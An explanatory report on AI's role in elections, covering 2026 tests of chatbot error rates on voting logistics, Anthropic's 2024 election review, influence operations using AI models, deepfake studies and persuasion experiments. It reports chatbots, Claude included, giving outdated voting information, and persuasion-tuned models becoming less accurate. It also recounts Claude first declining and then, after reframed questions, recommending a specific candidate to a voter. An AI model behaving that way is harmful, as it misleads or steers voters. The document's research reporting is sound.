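Outside tests in 2026 produced very different error rates, partly because they asked different things.

| Test | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, follow-up in three states | ChatGPT, Google AI | No factual errors, down from 8.2% and 6.9% in 2025 |
| Forum AI, May | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error |
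| Dewey Square Group, October | Seven, including Claude | 13.9% of voting-logistics answers outdated or inaccurate |

The first row is the most encouraging, but CyberScoop notes that ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor in 88.9% of the relevant tests. States United (2026), a group that works on election rules, also found that the two platforms sent voters to their state's official election site less than half the time. The Forum AI figure, from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), covers election questions in general, including politics, so it is weaker evidence on polling places and deadlines.

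The October study is the most relevant to Claude. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR covered it the day before the vote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Across all seven chatbots, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

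Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. The timing may also have made Claude's results worse, because the researchers collected these answers in October and Anthropic did not expect to release its Democracy Works feature until later that month. Even so, a one-in-three error rate is hard to reconcile with the April search results unless Claude often searched and still answered incorrectly.

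In its December retrospective, Anthropic concluded that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. That can be true even if the October error rate is right. In one of the study's examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, and a link to TurboVote corrects such a mistake only for voters who click it.

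## What low usage says about AI's effect on the 2024 elections

People who ask whether AI mattered in an election may have any of four things in mind:

1. use: how often people turn to AI tools for political purposes
2. misuse: how often they use those tools to deceive or to break a company's rules
3. spread: how many people see what the tools produce
4. effect: whether any of this changes beliefs or votes

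Anthropic measured how much people used Claude for election-related purposes, but it could count only the misuse it caught. It offered an argument but no data about how widely AI-generated content spread, and it did not study the effect on the elections.

Some readers have still drawn conclusions about AI's effect on elections from reports like Anthropic's. In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) called the attempted rule-breaking on Claude "not all that grim" because under 1% of conversations touched on elections. Frazier concluded from several AI companies' reports that bad actors had "marginal to no success" in using AI to shape US elections.

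Applied to Claude alone, the argument has four premises:

- Few conversations with Claude concerned elections.
- Few of those conversations broke the rules.
- Claude produced only text, so it could not make deepfakes.
- Claude produced that text in private chats, with no feed to spread it.

These four premises seem to imply that Claude had little effect on the 2024 elections. The review contains all four, but Anthropic does not draw that conclusion.

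### Small shares of an unknown total

The review does not give the total number of conversations. If 0.5% of them were about elections, every 100 million would include 500,000 election conversations. If one in a thousand of those came from someone writing propaganda, that would be 500 conversations, each of which could produce dozens of posts.

Some single uses also matter far more than others, though a company's usage statistics would count each as one session among millions. The best-known AI deception of the US campaign was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the New Orleans magician who made the audio spent 20 minutes and $1 on it.

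The low rate of rule-breaking is reassuring about deliberate abuse, but most of what might sway a voter does not break any rules. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude for analysis or explanation. If Claude's answers had favoured one side, any influence on voters would have come through conversations that Anthropic considered legitimate. Anthropic tested whether Claude treated candidates evenly, but the review does not include the results.

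### Text and private chats

Anthropic argues that text-only output eliminates the threat of deepfakes, and that one-to-one chats carry less risk of amplification than social media, where algorithms promote some posts over others. Both points describe Claude.ai fairly, but users can post text from a chat anywhere or use it as the script for a fake recording made with another tool. API customers can program their own software to send the output wherever they choose, without copying it by hand.

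OpenAI saw this happen in 2024. Its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes four networks that used its models for at least some election content. One wrote comments about Rwanda's election, which various accounts posted on X. An Iranian operation wrote comments and long articles about the US election. An Israeli company wrote comments about India's election for less than 24 hours before OpenAI stopped it. The fourth network focused on Azerbaijan but also commented on the European Parliament elections in France. The fake accounts that Anthropic discovered in March 2025 show that operators could use Claude in the same way.

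However, OpenAI found that most of these posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments. It put all four networks in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of the impact of covert operations, which means they had limited ability to reach real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in May about five earlier operations. A hoax about the use of AI had the widest social media reach of any deceptive activity in the October case studies.

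Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that generative AI makes misinformation easier to create but not easier to distribute, and that distribution is the harder part. This supports a weaker version of Anthropic's argument, that an anonymous operator who uses Claude still has to find an audience, which politicians and celebrities already have.

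### What outside studies counted

None of the main outside assessments of 2024 tied an election result to AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

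In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell gave a parliamentary committee two reasons for the lack of a visible effect. First, there was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers. Second, the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions instead of winning over undecided voters.

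The US campaign had more viral AI disinformation than the earlier elections, though the institute still considered the volume moderate. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the research, describes how the institute traced three prominent deepfakes. They spread mainly through people with large followings. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning figures, and the video peaked after Elon Musk reshared it. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt on Donald Trump's life, and news organisations helped spread it by reporting that it was fake.

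The summary also mentions a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This is weak evidence that deepfakes changed votes, because people cannot know how they would have voted otherwise. Some respondents may also have meant that a deepfake strengthened a choice they had already made.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 examples of political AI use in a database kept by *WIRED* magazine and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. For instance, candidates had used AI to translate speeches, and one with laryngitis had used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary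 editing or staging, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US election.

Meta could count AI content across whole platforms. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation around major elections, including those in the US, India, Indonesia, Mexico and the EU. Covert networks had made only "incremental" gains in productivity from generative AI. Meta's image generator also rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Harris, Trump and their running mates in the month before the US vote. That figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 100 or so enforcement actions, because Meta was counting refused requests and Anthropic was counting steps against users.

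The least reassuring figures come from *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. The IPIE collected 215 incidents of generative AI use from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of those countries had at least one incident, and 69% of the incidents were harmful according to the descriptions it collected.

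These figures are consistent with the others. The 215 incidents were spread over 40 countries, or about five each. The IPIE built its database from media coverage, and journalists are more likely to report a fake confession than a translated leaflet. The IPIE also acknowledged that AI's impact on a particular election remains difficult to measure.

All these assessments are consistent with the review's finding of limited misuse, but they do not independently confirm it, because they measured different things. Anthropic counted conversations, while the others counted viral posts, fact-checked items or reported incidents. The other assessments are also likely to miss the output of a text-only chatbot, since a misleading paragraph written by Claude looks like any other, without the visible flaws that a fake video may have. A fact-checker who rates the paragraph false may never learn that Claude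 wrote it.

Some of the damage in 2024 required no AI output, so no company's usage figures could capture it. Speakers at a Harvard panel, summarised in the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024), noted that several politicians had dismissed unflattering but true events as AI-generated. Stockwell reports that people in the UK accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because the candidate's profile picture looked edited, and that the candidate received online abuse.

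### The missing data

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, argue that researchers have too little data to reach a firm verdict, reassuring or alarming, on what AI did in 2024. They came to this view after trying to collect such data themselves. They accept that the worst predictions did not come true.

A team at New York University worked with the main US association of political consultants to build an archive of AI use in campaigns. Very few consultants sent anything in, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's political ad libraries by eye for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the downloadable data did not include the label. They ended up with 71 examples.

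Brennen and colleagues reject the claim that "political misinformation is not an AI problem", which is the second half of Kapoor and Narayanan's title. Kapoor and Narayanan considered that their database might be missing many entries, but pointed out that other databases were of similar size. That is limited reassurance if the databases all missed the same kinds of cases. Many of the 71 examples had already received national coverage, so several teams may have found these and overlooked more obscure ones.

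The objection is strongest for local races, private messages and text. It is weaker for national campaigns, because a deepfake that changed many votes would have had to reach many people, and somebody would probably have noticed it.

Chatbot records are even harder to study than political ads because there is no public library of conversations. Frazier praised Anthropic for creating Clio but wanted it to share such tools with trusted researchers, and noted that Meta had scrapped its research tool, CrowdTangle. Frazier also wanted post-election reports to be fuller than Anthropic's, which the company labelled a four-minute read.

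### What one conversation can change

A private conversation can persuade the person taking part, even if no one else sees it. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured this effect.

Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and asked how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that covers the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of that effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate than among existing supporters.

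The researchers ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions on the ballot measure moved by more than 10 points. Voters presumably had weaker prior views on psychedelics than on Trump. Ballot measures are also among the contests where Claude users in 2026 were most likely to ask for help deciding.

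The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), was much larger. It had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model designed for maximum persuasion would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

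Three of their results bear directly on Anthropic's arguments:

- Conversation persuaded better than text alone. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more effective than reading a 200-word message it had written, a difference of 2.9 points. This implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, so copied text can persuade too, if people read it.
- Facts and evidence worked best. Telling a model to argue with information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.
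- The more persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. With the information instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Claude also mostly gave information in its election conversations, but the models in these experiments were instructed to persuade people. The *Science* study did not test Claude, and it does not show that a chatbot answering a neutral question moves opinion in a consistent direction.

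Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. In ordinary life, people can also ignore a chatbot, and they hear opposing views. Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention perhaps the most important limit on persuasion, since it is unclear how many people would have a long political argument with an AI outside a paid study.

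If 13% of voters each had one conversation with a chatbot that argued for the same candidate, and each moved by 2.5 points, average support across the electorate would shift by only 0.13 × 2.5, or about 0.3 points. A month later, the shift would be about 0.1 points. These are points on an opinion scale, and somebody who moves from 20 to 23 will probably still vote the same way. The scenario is also extreme, because ordinary chatbots do not all campaign for one side. Any effect in 2024 was therefore probably much smaller, though even a small one could matter in a very close race.

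Persuasive ability has not stood still since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has its main finding in its title.

### How many voters asked a chatbot

The 13% in that calculation comes from a survey of 2,499 adults by the UK's AI Security Institute around the July 2024 general election. The institute reported that as many as 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to as many as 13% of all eligible voters, had used AI in the week before the vote to look for political information relevant to their choice.

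This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that under 1% of conversations touched on elections. If every user had 200 conversations in a year and one was about an election, elections would account for only 0.5% of conversations even though every user had discussed one. A low share of conversations therefore does not show that few voters consulted a chatbot. The British survey covered chatbots in general, so it does not show how many consulted Claude.

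Consulting a chatbot may also benefit voters. The paper behind the survey, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), found that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from their own internet searches.

Spill's *How AI is shaping elections* reports a later British survey, which suggests that use of AI for political information may have more than doubled since July 2024, although the samples differ. Fact-checking was the most common purpose. Only 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI to help decide whom to vote for.

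By 2026, some Americans were using AI for much of the work of filling in a ballot. *Who should I vote for?*, a *New York Times* article published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to choose. Claude at first declined. Taylor then asked for progressive groups' recommendations and for strategic options in the mayoral race, and Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Another Californian, faced with 61 candidates for governor, finished a ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour. A Baltimore voter estimated spending one hour on research, down from 20 the previous time.

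Each of these conversations would add almost nothing to the share of use related to elections, and none involved deception, but each influenced several votes or at least saved the voter from working out several choices alone. David Rand of Cornell University, a researcher on both persuasion studies, warned in the article that chatbots tend to mirror a user's existing views. If so, their main effect may be to match voters with candidates they already lean towards, as a party's voter guide does.

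Campaigns are already adapting to voters like these. According to the same article, strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, hoping for more favourable answers.
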